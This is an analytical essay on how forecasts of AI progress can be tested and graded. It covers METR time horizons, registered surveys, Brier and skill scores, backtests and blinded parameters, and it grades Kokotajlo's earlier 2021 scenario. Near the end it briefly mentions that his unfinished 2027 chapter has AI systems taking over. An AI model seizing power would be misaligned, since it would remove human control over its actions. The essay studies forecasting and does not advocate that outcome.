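The trajectory reaches full automation of AI research in February 2027 and powerful AI in March. Between March and June 2026, task length grows tenfold, which is 3.3 doublings in three months. In the comments on the LessWrong copy of *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Greenblatt confirmed that this path requires doubling times of less than a month. He expected a doubling time of about five and a half months.

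METR's trend gave a much slower path, with a 50% horizon of 16 hours and an 80% horizon of 3 hours by the end of 2026. Greenblatt expected December 2026 on this path to look roughly like March on the Anthropic path, with engineers about 1.75 times as fast.

He also thought that extending the trend to tasks that take several months and expecting powerful AI soon afterwards would give dates that were too early. METR compares AI with good engineers, not the best ones, and the last few skills that AI lacks may be the hardest to train. Even after AI automated engineering, powerful AI might take another one to four years.

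He considered several reasons why progress might beat the trend. AI could speed up AI research, but he estimated that even a tenfold speedup of engineers might make AI progress only about 70% faster. Superexponential growth could begin, but it would have to take hold almost fully within two doublings. A breakthrough could also happen, but he thought AI gets one large enough to break a trend only about once a decade. One commenter checked his 6% estimate using Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate how long a pattern will last. Under this rule, a trend that has held for six years has a 7/8 chance of holding for a seventh, then an 8/9 chance of holding for an eighth, so the chance of a break within two years is 2/9, or 22%. If half of such breaks are upward, the chance of an upward break is 11%. That is an upper limit for his estimate, because most upward breaks would not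 be large enough.

Greenblatt had more sympathy for the argument that AI systems had gone from barely working as software agents to being fairly good at it in eighteen months, so another eighteen months might be enough. On this view, the trend was too recent to trust much.

### What happened to the checkpoints

Progress was faster than METR's slower path. Claude Mythos Preview, which METR tested in March 2026, had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours, and METR's May figures put its 80% horizon at 3 hours 6 minutes. AI had reached both values Greenblatt gave for December about nine months early. Part of this lead may come from METR's new task suite, which raised GPT-5's 50% horizon by 55%. If horizons double every six months, that increase equals nearly four months of progress. But Claude Opus 4.5's horizon rose by only 11%, so the new suite probably doesn't explain most of the lead.

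The result also meets the March checkpoint on the Anthropic path, at least by Greenblatt's conversion, which halves the 16 hours to eight, a working day. Anthropic had been using Mythos Preview internally since 24 February. Greenblatt later put the gap between METR's tasks and ordinary company work at a factor of two or three, and a factor of three would reduce the result to a little over five hours. METR's confidence interval for the model is also wide. Still, Anthropic met or nearly met the checkpoint on time, though Greenblatt had derived it from a prediction he considered 6% likely.

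Estimates differ on whether AI met the speed-up of 1.8. In April, Anthropic's staff reported fourfold gains in coding, well above even the almost threefold gain the path required in June. Kokotajlo, who discounted those reports, estimated only a twofold gain in August. We can't settle the question for June with time horizons either, because 160 hours is far longer than METR's longest task.

The September checkpoint may have been met, though the evidence is indirect. In November, Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI alone was speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.7. If Greenblatt was right that engineers working ten times as fast would speed up progress by about 70%, this corresponds to a tenfold speed-up in engineering, twice what the checkpoint required. But AI may be helping with more than engineering, and both the estimate and the conversion are rough. A tenfold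 speed-up is also hard to reconcile with METR's finding that models were still bad at designing new evaluations. An indirect argument like this is less likely to work for December's checkpoint, the full automation of research engineering.

### Greenblatt's later view

Greenblatt changed his forecast well before most of the checkpoints were due. In spring 2026, Redwood Research published his new estimate that AI had a little under a 30% chance of automating AI research by the end of 2028, up from about 15%. He gave about 26% for full automation and 30% for a slightly weaker milestone, when a company would rather lose all its human researchers than go back to the AI of 2020.

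Claude Opus 4.5, OpenAI's Codex 5.2 and then Opus 4.6 had all beaten Greenblatt's expectations. He also reported that METR's 50% horizon had doubled roughly every three and a half months in 2025, almost exactly the rate a commenter on his earlier post had argued for. He had expected progress to be slower in 2026 than in 2025 but now expected it to be faster, partly because companies were about to use much more computing power for training.

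He was most clearly wrong about software tasks that are easy to check and need no new ideas. He had expected AI systems' 50% horizon on these tasks to be about four times as long as on METR's suite, but he now thought it was about 20 times as long, and perhaps more than 100 times. An AI system can write tests for such a task and keep improving its program until it passes them, so a mistake along the way rarely ruins the result.

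He had seen this in his own trials. On two software projects that would take people 3 to 30 years of work, AI systems seemed to complete 3 to 12 months' worth. On a difficult AI research task, they made between a few days' and a little over a week's worth of progress. They often chose poor ideas and wasted time on small adjustments. He thought this kind of judgement was improving much more slowly than their general ability to work as agents.

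This difference affects how the checkpoints would be graded. One checkpoint, for October or November 2026, was that AI could usually complete huge software projects with clear tests, such as rewriting the compiler for the Rust programming language. By the spring, Claude had already written a compiler for the simpler language C almost entirely on its own. A grader who looked at such projects would have found the world ahead of the Anthropic path, while one who looked at research judgement would have found it well behind.

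Greenblatt had written in advance how he would respond to different results. If 2026 went as he expected, he would move his dates slightly later. He could expect this without moving them at once, because a small chance of a large change towards earlier dates can balance a likely small change towards later ones. Suppose he gives full automation by the end of 2028 a probability of 15%. If there is an 80% chance that an ordinary year will lower it to 10% and a 20% chance that a very fast one will raise it to 35%, the average is still 15%. What happened in early 2026 was much closer to the very fast case.

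He had also decided how much the June checkpoint would change his forecast. If AI systems were making engineers at least three times as fast by then and usually completing several-week tasks, he would raise his probability of powerful AI by early 2027 from 6% to perhaps 15%, a likelihood ratio of just under three. Even if progress had kept up with the Anthropic path for eight months, he would still think powerful AI was unlikely by that date.

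## Safeguards: registered forecasts, held-back data and blind choices

Greenblatt's checkpoints were a fair test because he wrote down dates and thresholds before anyone knew the results. A registered forecast is a more formal version, in which the forecaster publishes the forecast with a date and states beforehand how to decide whether it came true. This stops forecasters from moving the date, switching to a more favorable measure or remembering their forecast as more accurate than it was. They can still register many forecasts and advertise only the best one.

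AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey* collected registered forecasts on many of the same quantities as *AI 2027*. Respondents predicted benchmark scores, revenue, risk ratings and public concern at the end of 2025. The survey was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, closing more than two months before *AI 2027* came out. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports 421 respondents after filtering.

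On SWE-bench Verified, the organisers counted only a system's first attempt at each problem, because working programmers can't check their attempts against the benchmark's hidden tests. This rule excluded the 71.7% that OpenAI had just reported for its o3 model, which the organisers understood to be the best of five attempts. On Cybench, a set of 40 tasks from professional hacking contests, they used the August 2024 version so that later changes couldn't affect the result.

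### The results for 2025

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, reviewed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. Most respondents came through AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X. About three quarters had some professional or academic experience in AI, though most of those had five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, and three quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. Their outlook was therefore much closer than the public's to that of *AI 2027*.

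| Measure | Value given to forecasters | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result | 80% intervals containing the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
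| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% | 73% |

Forecasters were too optimistic about SWE-bench Verified, too pessimistic about Cybench and OSWorld, and nearly right about the other two benchmarks. They underestimated revenue by almost half and expected over three times as much public concern as the poll found.

The two largest underestimates both started from figures that were too low. The starting figure for revenue, $4.7 billion, used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, but the total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. On Cybench, the organisers gave 35% as the best score because they didn't know that a US government institute had measured 45% for OpenAI's o1. A better starting value would not have fixed the revenue forecast, because many respondents expected revenue to double or triple and it grew almost fivefold.

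The combined median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was almost exactly right only because two errors offset each other. OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open, and the best score jumped from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast made before the announcement was about 30 percentage points too low, and the median forecast made afterwards was about 10 points too high.

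If forecasters judge their uncertainty well, about 80% of their 80% intervals should contain the result. Across all seven measures, 77% of about 900 intervals did. This is weaker evidence of good judgment than 900 independent intervals would give, because they concern only seven results and one surprise can make dozens of them wrong together. This happened with revenue, where only 58% of the intervals contained the result.

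The survey respondents were about right on benchmarks, but this does not support their median date for human-level machine intelligence, 2030, over later dates. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* points out that their accuracy "would naively indicate" that the world is on track for 2030. However, respondents who expected such machines after 2030 did slightly better on the benchmark questions than those who expected them sooner, and the difference was well within chance.

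Three of the project's staff did well under their own names. Jonas Vollmer came 10th of 413, Thomas Larsen 16th and Kokotajlo 41st. They chose to be named when they took the survey, before their scores could be known. All three also overestimated progress on at least one benchmark, with Vollmer doing worst on SWE-bench Verified and the other two on RE-Bench.

Public predictions made outside surveys did much worse. Jessica Taylor's *2025 in AI predictions* grades twelve and finds one correct and one partly correct. Most of the others expected too much progress. One predicted a score of 75% on the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam, where the best result was 37.2%. Taylor notes that people who make striking short-term predictions tend to be those who expect striking progress. A survey that asks everyone the same questions reduces this bias, although its results still depend on who chooses to answer.

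### Forecasts for 2026

The AI Futures Project and AI Digest ran a second survey, which closed on 25 January 2026 and included new questions on uplift. Its questions resolve at the end of December, so it has no results yet. One is about the doubling time of METR's time horizon. Traders in a Manifold prediction market on the same question, *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?*, at one point gave a median of just under four months and a 5% chance of more than seven.

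The market's rules allow a new METR task suite if it is a clear successor and tasks of the same length are comparably difficult. Someone will have to judge whether METR's November update qualifies. This is a far smaller judgement than choosing a measure after seeing the results, but it may still affect the answer.

Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the 2025 survey, registered a median of 24 hours for the best 50% time horizon at the end of 2026. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, she explains that she went above the long-run trend, which implied a little under 20 hours, because recent growth might have been faster. Within about a month she thought her forecast was too low. By March, Claude Mythos Preview had reached at least 16 hours. METR's old suite can't reliably measure horizons longer than that, so it may never be possible to use it to measure the size of her error.

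The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists, superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts) and members of the public. It surveyed the panel between 20 April and 11 May for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Of the experts and superforecasters, 264 had also answered the panel's first survey in 2025.

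The median forecast for the best 80% time horizon by the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 hours among superforecasters and 3 hours among the public. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR reported 3 hours 6 minutes for Mythos Preview. This was already above the public's median and only about a seventh of a doubling below the experts', a gap of about two weeks at a doubling time of four months.

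The survey gave panelists a starting value of 1.5 hours. Reaching 3.4 hours by the end of December requires a doubling time of about seven months, which is METR's long-run trend. So the experts had in effect predicted a return to the old pace, while the AI Futures Project was using a doubling time of four to four and a half months. The experts expected growth to slow even further after December, since their median date for an 80% horizon of eight hours was 2030, compared with 2028 for the superforecasters.

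People disagree about what would prove that AGI exists, so the same panel also forecasts when more than half of its members will agree that it does. The median expert gave an 80% chance that this will happen before 2100 and, if it does, a median year of 2050. Together these imply only about a 40% chance by 2050 (80% × 50%), so quoting that year without the condition makes the forecast sound earlier than it is.

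Questions about what a panel will later say are easy to misread. A respondent who is sure that 30% of the panel will eventually judge progress to have been rapid should answer 30% when asked what share will say so, but should put the chance that most of the panel will say so close to zero. Readers commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* found that the institute had confused these two quantities when it reported one of its questions. titotal published a full explanation, and the institute corrected its report. Outsiders could find the mistake because registration had preserved the question's exact wording.

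Who takes part also matters for questions about the economy, so *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) compares academic economists, AI company employees, AI policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and the general public. Some of these effects will be measurable long after today's benchmarks are obsolete. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* includes a question on what share of new hires at 15 large technology companies will have at most a year's experience. That share is now about 7%, and the median expert expects it to be 7.8% at the end of 2040.

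### The Brier score

The Brier score measures the error of a probability. For a yes-or-no question it is

Brier score = (p − o)²

where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Zero is perfect, 1 is the worst possible score, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25. Forecasters do best on average by giving their real opinion. If someone believes an event has probability q but reports p, the expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is lowest when p equals q.

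The 2025 survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of the risks from its own models. We can score the median answers directly.

| OpenAI's risk rating | Median probability of a rise | Result | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity, from low to medium | 60% | Yes | 0.16 |
| Model autonomy, from low to medium | 65% | Yes | 0.12 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, from medium to high | 30% | Yes | 0.49 |

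The average is 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% every time, but this depends on one decision by the organisers. In May 2025 Binksmith and colleagues expected to mark the weapons question as ambiguous, because OpenAI had replaced the framework it referred to, but they eventually resolved it as "yes". Without that question the average is 0.14, much better than guessing. Although the decision counted against the median forecaster, it shows that even a registered question can need interpretation. The organisers did leave out a fourth question, on persuasion, because OpenAI had dropped the category.

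### Beating a simple baseline

A forecast is useful if it beats something that anyone could have written down without much thought. A skill score makes the comparison:

skill score = 1 − (forecaster's Brier score ÷ baseline's Brier score)

A score of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than the baseline, and a negative score is worse than the baseline. For AI progress, a natural baseline is that the trend continues. Suppose the best 80% time horizon is an hour and a half in April. Doubling every four months would make it six hours in December, and the baseline spreads its probabilities around that value. Two forecasters give their own probabilities, and the horizon turns out to be five hours.

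| Horizon in December | Trend continues | Forecaster A | Forecaster B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 2 hours | 95% | 95% | 90% | Yes |
| Over 4 hours | 70% | 85% | 40% | Yes |
| Over 8 hours | 35% | 20% | 10% | No |
| Average Brier score | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.13 | |
| Skill score | 0 | 0.70 | −0.77 | |

B's score of 0.13 is better than the 0.25 from always answering 50%, but B would have done better still by simply extending the trend.

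A baseline needs a range, because a single line on a graph gives no probabilities. Ho and colleagues estimate that if their combined benchmark scale keeps rising at the current rate, the time horizon will reach 17 weeks by October 2028, with a 95% interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. They call this a naive extrapolation and note that AI might speed up AI research. It is a good baseline for *AI 2027* because the scenario adds that speed-up to the trend.

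*Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* shows how a missing baseline can mislead. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) asked six AI models whether particular scientific advances would happen by a given date. The best model was right 52.6% of the time, while always answering "no" would have been right 57% of the time. Without that comparison, the model would seem slightly better than chance.

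The registered survey can also serve as a baseline for the scenario. *AI 2027* predicted annualised revenue of $18 billion for the leading company alone, while the median survey respondent expected $16 billion for three companies together. OpenAI alone reached about $20 billion, so the scenario was much closer. The scenario did worse on SWE-bench Verified, where it predicted 85% by the middle of the year and the survey forecast was 88% by the end. The comparison is rough because the scenario drew on a few more months of information than the survey.

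### How many questions it takes

Scores on a few questions are mostly luck. Suppose each event in a set has a 70% chance of happening, and one forecaster always says 70% while another always says 60%. The first forecaster's Brier score is better by 0.01 on average, but the difference on a single question has a standard deviation of about 0.09. The better forecaster's expected lead is twice its standard error only after about 340 independent questions.

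Differences of this size matter in practice. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of results from the forecasting site Metaculus, reports that recalibrating AI systems' probabilities (adjusting them all by a formula learned from past results) improved their Brier score by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions. A yearly survey with about a dozen questions is too small to detect such an improvement or to distinguish a very good forecaster from a lucky one.

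Time-horizon data allow a finer comparison because each attempt at a task either succeeds or fails, so a statistical model that gives each attempt a probability of success can be scored on all of them. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) does this with METR's public data and finds a model that predicts success better overall than the usual curve with one slope for every AI system. This tests how well a horizon summarises today's systems, not the accuracy of any forecast about next year's.

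### Why a story alone has no score

The story in *AI 2027* gives no probabilities, so there is no p to put into the formula. Treating each statement as certain would be unfair, because a statement the authors thought 80% likely would get the worst possible score of 1 if it failed, instead of 0.64. The story as a whole is also less likely than its parts. If it made 20 independent statements, each with an 80% chance of coming true, the chance that all of them came true would be about 1%.

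This also limits what a pace multiplier can show. A multiplier of 0.65 shows how far events lag behind the scenario, but not whether the authors should be surprised. It is an ordinary result if they thought anything from 0.4 to 1.3 was likely, but a serious error if they were confident of at least 0.9.

The forecasts published beside the story do have probabilities. With Lifland's parameters, the original time-horizon model gave about a 55% chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027, and the corrected version gave about 30%. Their Brier scores will be 0.30 and 0.09 if no superhuman coder exists by then, and 0.20 and 0.49 if one does. Only one of the twelve public predictions that Taylor graded had a numerical probability, a 60% chance that an OpenAI model would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics in 2025. None did, so its Brier score was 0.36.

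### Holding back data

A backtest lets forecasters try out a method without waiting years. To guard against overfitting, they build a model using only data up to some past date and then see how well it predicts what came next.

The clearest example for AI benchmarks is *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025), which compared six ways of predicting a leading model's benchmark score. Two used an S-shaped curve to predict the score directly from the model's release date or from the computing power used to train it. The other four first predicted a general measure of ability, then used that to predict the score. This measure was either a single number summarising results on many benchmarks or the model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers and choose the better one.

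They sorted 38 models by release date and divided them into four groups of about equal size. They fitted each method to the first group to predict the second, to the first two to predict the third, and to the first three to predict the fourth, so every prediction used only earlier models. The table shows the typical error for the leading models, where 0.10 means ten percentage points.

| Route to the benchmark score | Starting from training compute | Starting from release date |
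|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.119 | 0.125 |
| Through Elo rating | 0.197 | 0.095 |
| Through the benchmark summary | 0.105 | 0.082 |

The best method predicted scores from release date by way of the benchmark summary. For their forecasts, Pimpale and colleagues used the second-best method, which used Elo ratings instead, because nearly every leading model has an Elo rating but many lack some benchmark results. They also made separate forecasts for two levels of effort, a low one for models in a simple set-up and a high one for the best public systems. They did this because Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified with their own simple set-up, while the best public system built on the same model solved 62.2%.

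### How the forecasts for January 2026 did

The results of the AI Digest survey allow a check, since they give the best scores at the end of 2025.

| Benchmark | Pimpale and colleagues: best systems | Pimpale and colleagues: simple set-up | Survey median | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 87% | 54% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 66% | 55% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | None | 0.73 | 1.1 | 1.13 |

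The forecast for SWE-bench Verified was six points too high, within the typical error in the backtest. The Cybench forecast was 16 points too low. Pimpale and colleagues made no high forecast for RE-Bench because nobody had published results from a well-optimised system, so it is harsh to compare their forecast of 0.73 with the best score. But they also expected AI to match the human expert baseline of 1 around December 2026, and it did so at least a year earlier. That result fell within their 95% interval, but the interval was so wide, from August 2025 to May 2033, that few results would have fallen outside it.

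The simple method and the 421 respondents made similar errors on the first two benchmarks, which suggests that the respondents' judgement added little beyond the trend. The respondents did far better than the method on RE-Bench, perhaps because they allowed for companies working hard on that kind of task.

The backtest couldn't have revealed these errors. Almost all of the 38 models came from a period when companies improved AI mainly by training on more text, but by 2025 companies were also training models to reason at length before answering. Pimpale and colleagues said this might make their forecasts too low. They also had little evidence about long-range accuracy, since some of their test periods lasted only two months and they were forecasting almost a year ahead. And the backtest used question-and-answer benchmarks, while the forecasts were for agent tasks.

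### When the answer leaks into the test

A backtest is a fair test only if the forecast uses no data from the period it predicts. Suppose someone tests METR's trend starting from GPT-4's 50% horizon of 3.5 minutes in March 2023. Doubling every seven months predicts about 83 minutes by the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. METR measured 320 minutes, so the prediction is almost two doublings too low. Even this prediction relies on later data, because METR calculated the seven-month doubling time partly from models released after March 2023. A strict backtest would have to estimate the doubling time from the few earlier models alone.

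The same problem affects AI systems that make forecasts. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) describes tests in which a system may read only documents published before the forecast date. Over time, however, developers train new models on data that includes the outcomes, and a system may then reproduce the answer from its training data. The paper proposes a procedure that can generate new questions for any date, so testers can keep using questions dated later than a model's training data.

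Human forecasters can't forget what they know either. Someone who designs a growth model in 2026 and holds back the data from 2025 has still seen those data, and will probably not consider a model that would have missed the rise of coding agents. A backtest is therefore a weaker safeguard than a registered forecast, but it is faster and can reveal a broken model in an afternoon.

### Running the AI 2027 model backwards

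titotal carried out such a test on the *AI 2027* timelines model. The model assumes that AI speeds up AI research more and more as a superhuman coder gets closer. Research speed in 2024 counts as 1. The simulation starts with a speed of about 1.1 and moves forward a day at a time. On the first day the world makes 1.1 days' worth of progress, which raises the speed slightly for the second day, and so on until the superhuman coder arrives.

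titotal ran the same rule backwards by making the time step negative, so that each day removed progress and lowered the speed. By 2022, the speed had fallen to about 0.6 of its 2024 level. From this, titotal found that the model made present progress 66% faster than in 2022, while Jurkovic's own estimate was 3% to 30%.

The authors had tried to include this estimate by setting the starting speed at 1.1. That fixed one point on the curve but not its slope, so nothing kept the speed near 1 in 2022, when AI tools contributed almost nothing. titotal found that, with the formula as written, setting the speed to 1 in 2022 and 1.1 at the start would leave it at only 1.17 when the superhuman coder arrives. AI would then hardly speed up research, which contradicts the scenario, so the formula had to change. The authors later corrected it.

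The model's authors could have run this test before publication, since it needed no new measurements and compared the model only with one of their own beliefs. The test can expose mistakes, but a model that passes may still be wrong about future dates, because many curves give similar values for 2022 and then diverge.

### Choosing parameters without seeing the date

When no data can settle a parameter, forecasters have to use judgement, and they may lean towards values that give the date they already expect. They can prevent this by choosing the values blind, before they see what date those values give. Physicists do something similar when they add a secret offset to their data and remove it only after fixing their method of analysis.

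The AI Futures authors say they did their best not to look at the model's results while choosing parameters for their August 2026 update, though they might still have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views. The one exception they state is that Lifland looked at the results of the simplified uplift model before he set his uplift parameters. This matters because they give the uplift method the most weight in their combined forecasts.

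Blinding is especially hard with a model this simple, because anyone who knows the formula can roughly work out the date in their head. If uplift minus one has to double 4.25 times, a doubling time of five months puts the automated coder in May 2028, and four months puts it in January 2028. Kokotajlo says he didn't do this calculation, and that he only guessed the parameters before the group calculated the dates. Readers can't verify this, and he also knew that his previous median was mid-2028.

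In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo lowered his horizon requirement for an automated coder because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him, so the choice was not blind. Learning from a new model is reasonable, but the requirement is supposed to describe the job, which had not become easier. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much he learned about the requirement and how much he adjusted it to give an earlier date that now felt right.

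A stricter procedure would take little effort. One person could run the model and add a random number of months to every date the other forecasters see. That person would remove the offset only after the others had submitted their final parameters, with a sentence explaining each. The forecasters could also submit their parameters without seeing one another's choices. These steps would make agreement between the forecasters more informative, though they would not make the guesses accurate.

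### Frozen versions and rival paths

A frozen version is a copy of the model, with its parameters and outputs, that nobody changes after a stated date. Without one, the model can change while critics and graders are assessing it. titotal wrote most of the critique of *AI 2027* about the April 2025 model and had to link to an archived copy, because Lifland released an updated model on 8 June, shortly before the critique appeared. Lifland had good reasons for the update, but readers still need to be able to tell which version produced which graph, and public code alone doesn't ensure that.

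It also helps to publish rival trajectories in advance, with the values each implies for the same dates. Readers can then see which results would favour one over another, and the forecaster can't later choose the rival that is easiest to beat. Greenblatt did this when he set METR's slower path beside Anthropic's. *AI 2027* has two endings, but they follow the same course until the second half of 2027, so no result before then can favour either.

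A forecaster's curve is tested hardest against rival curves that someone else proposes. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fits a competing curve to the 15 models that METR had labelled as the state of the art. It objects that METR's main paper compared exponential growth only with a straight line and a hyperbola, and discussed other alternatives without giving figures to rule them out. Both sides use the same data, so results from new models can show which curve predicts better, provided that neither side refits its curve first.

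### Graders other than the authors

Because authors know best what they meant, they are useful but lenient graders of their own forecasts. Sarma and colleagues recommend that several independent institutions test influential AI forecasting models, compare them systematically with outcomes, and examine their main assumptions as critically as researchers do in climate science and economics. They add that these institutions should not belong to the organisations whose future they are predicting.

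The grading of the 2025 survey was only partly independent. Lifland decided how the questions resolved and chose the scoring method while some of his colleagues were competing. He kept his own entry anonymous for this reason, and the organisers had published most of the rules in advance, which limited his room for favouritism. Outsiders could also use the results to check the work. Epoch AI, for instance, raised the OSWorld result from 66.3% to 72.6% after publishing its review, and this change doubled the median forecaster's error on that question.

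Outside graders have to make judgements too. Taylor graded Amodei's prediction about AI writing 90% of code as false "in the relevant sense", because he did not consider lines of code a relevant measure. That may be right, but a grader who took Amodei's words literally would first have looked for a count of lines. Ideally, two people with different expectations would grade the same list separately and publish where they disagree. The reader who tracks 53 predictions from *AI 2027* provides a second opinion of this kind, although his categories differ from the authors'.

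### What AI 2027 had and lacked

| Safeguard | *AI 2027* |
|---|---|
| Dated public predictions | Yes, with numbers for benchmarks, revenue, valuation and computing power |
| Rules for resolving them | Partly: it named benchmarks but not the real company that stands for OpenBrain |
| Probabilities | In the timelines forecasts, but not in the story |
| Backtest before publication | No |
| Parameters chosen blind | Stated for the August 2026 update, with one exception |
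| Frozen versions | The story's text, but not the curve on its time-horizon graph |
| Rival trajectories | Only two endings with a shared beginning |
| Independent grading | By readers on their own initiative |

The story contains dozens of dated claims that graders can check. The authors also paid critics who found errors, and registered separate forecasts in a survey where strangers could outscore them. Most AI forecasts offer less than this. The missing safeguards mostly concern the timelines model and its graph, where critics and the authors themselves later found serious mistakes.

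The authors can still add safeguards for the untested part of the story. Before March 2027, they could state which evidence from inside a company would show that it has a superhuman coder, and who would judge it. Companies may keep such a system secret, or may have commercial reasons to claim one early. If nobody sets the rule beforehand, people who disagree about whether the forecast came true could each find a definition that supports them.

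## Older forecasts whose later course is known

It is too early to know whether the events of 2025 and 2026 were a good guide to the ending of *AI 2027*, but some older forecasts can be checked over a longer period. Two AI forecasts from 2020 and 2021, a climate pathway and a 1972 study of economic growth all matched events well on some measures. None has reached its final date, but we know enough about what happened next to judge how well those matches predicted the forecasts' later accuracy.

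### Kokotajlo's story of 2022 to 2026

In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Kokotajlo published *What 2026 looks like* (Kokotajlo, 2021). He wrote the story for a workshop, one year at a time, with the method he later used for *AI 2027*. He expected the real world to diverge from the story quickly. He wrote that anyone who wanted to hold this against him should produce an equally detailed story of their own from 2021 that had done better.

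In the story, companies turn language models into chatbots in 2022, and people find them fun but erratic. In 2023 the largest models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train and earn it back within about a year. By 2025 companies focus less on making models bigger than on letting them run longer before they answer. They also combine models into "bureaucracies", which Kokotajlo equates with today's agent frameworks, where one agent calls on another and a third reviews the work. In 2026 AI assistants finally become useful. All of this is close to what happened. Kokotajlo told Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, that he had asked himself at each stage what the obvious next step was, and that he had been somewhat lucky with the exact years.

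He also got a good deal wrong:

| | In the story | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| American limits on chip exports to China | 2024 | Late 2022 |
| AI plays the board game Diplomacy as well as experts | 2025 | Late 2022, with a caveat |
| New factories ease the chip shortage | 2024 | The shortage got worse |
| AI propaganda and censorship split the internet into ideological territories | By 2026 | Little sign of it |
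| Assistants that play video games with their users | 2026 | Too expensive for the revenue they would bring |
| People who talk regularly to chatbots | Hundreds of millions in 2026 | Billions, according to Kokotajlo |

A single pace multiplier would describe these results badly. The Diplomacy milestone was forecast for at least 41 months after publication and took about 15, a multiplier of 2.7 or more. The new chip factories came later than forecast, and the predicted division of the internet may never happen.

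The Diplomacy prediction also shows that a forecaster can be right about a milestone but wrong about how developers reach it. In the story, developers combine language models with game-playing AI, train the result on Diplomacy, and use the same technique to build the assistants of 2026. The real Diplomacy system, Cicero, matched good human players only when they didn't know they were playing against an AI. It didn't lead to today's agents, which companies built by training models on mathematics, coding and web research. A grader who checks only whether useful assistants arrived in 2026 will mark the forecast correct and miss the error about how they were built.

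Kokotajlo told Collier that he had basically got propaganda wrong, but that its effect might be as large as he predicted without anyone having noticed, since the people who run networks of fake accounts don't publish their results. He may be right about the lack of data, but if nobody can measure the effect, the prediction can't count in his favour.

### A systematic grading

*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) extracted 35 predictions from the chapters on 2022 to 2024 and graded each one.

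| Chapter | Right | Partly right or unclear | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 19 | 9 | 7 |

(The post itself prints totals of 8 and 6 in the last two columns, which don't match its rows.) The share of predictions that were right fell from 78% for 2022 to 44% for 2024. Claims about technology were generally more accurate than claims about society, and the grader thought Kokotajlo had, if anything, underestimated what AI systems would be able to do.

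The grader also rated each prediction's difficulty from 1, for something people already knew, to 5, for something no existing trend pointed to. These ratings are useful because easy predictions can inflate a score. Every prediction that was clearly wrong had a difficulty of at least 3. But the whole exercise took about an hour and relied mostly on intuition, and the grader changed several scores after showing them to Lifland, who was by then working with Kokotajlo on *AI 2027*.

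Another grader might well have reached different totals. For example, Kokotajlo wrote of 2024 that "we don't see anything substantially bigger" than the previous year's models. The 2025 grading lists this among his most impressive predictions, but Collier counted it among the things that didn't happen, because companies had trained some bigger models that year.

### How far the success supports AI 2027

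When Alexander introduced *AI 2027* on Astral Codex Ten, he wrote of Kokotajlo's earlier forecast, "He got it all right," and then listed three exceptions. OpenAI hired Kokotajlo about a year after that forecast came out, and its success is one reason so many people read *AI 2027*. Alexander, OpenAI and these readers singled him out after seeing how the earlier forecast had done.

Suppose that 5% of people who write such forecasts have real foresight, and that half of those match events as well as Kokotajlo did. If 2% of the others also do, the chance that a successful forecaster has foresight is 57%. If 20% of the others do, it is 12%. This chance depends mainly on how often forecasters without foresight succeed, which we can't estimate from the successes people remember. Most of the public predictions graded in *2025 in AI predictions* were wrong, and Kokotajlo says that Amodei and a few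 others at OpenAI and Anthropic expected AGI by now. A fairer test would grade every comparable forecast from 2021 in the same way, including the other stories from the workshop.

The story's ending also remains untested. In a comment written after ChatGPT's release, Kokotajlo said that his median estimate for the arrival of AGI was about 2029 when he wrote the story. In his unfinished chapter on 2027, AI systems take over. He wanted this on record because he thought many readers who expected transformative AI to be more than 20 years away had found the published chapters about right. He believes they overlooked how close the AI systems in those chapters were to automating AI research. But if people with such different expectations could all accept the same account of 2022 to 2026, its accuracy is weak evidence about which of them is right about when transformative AI will arrive.

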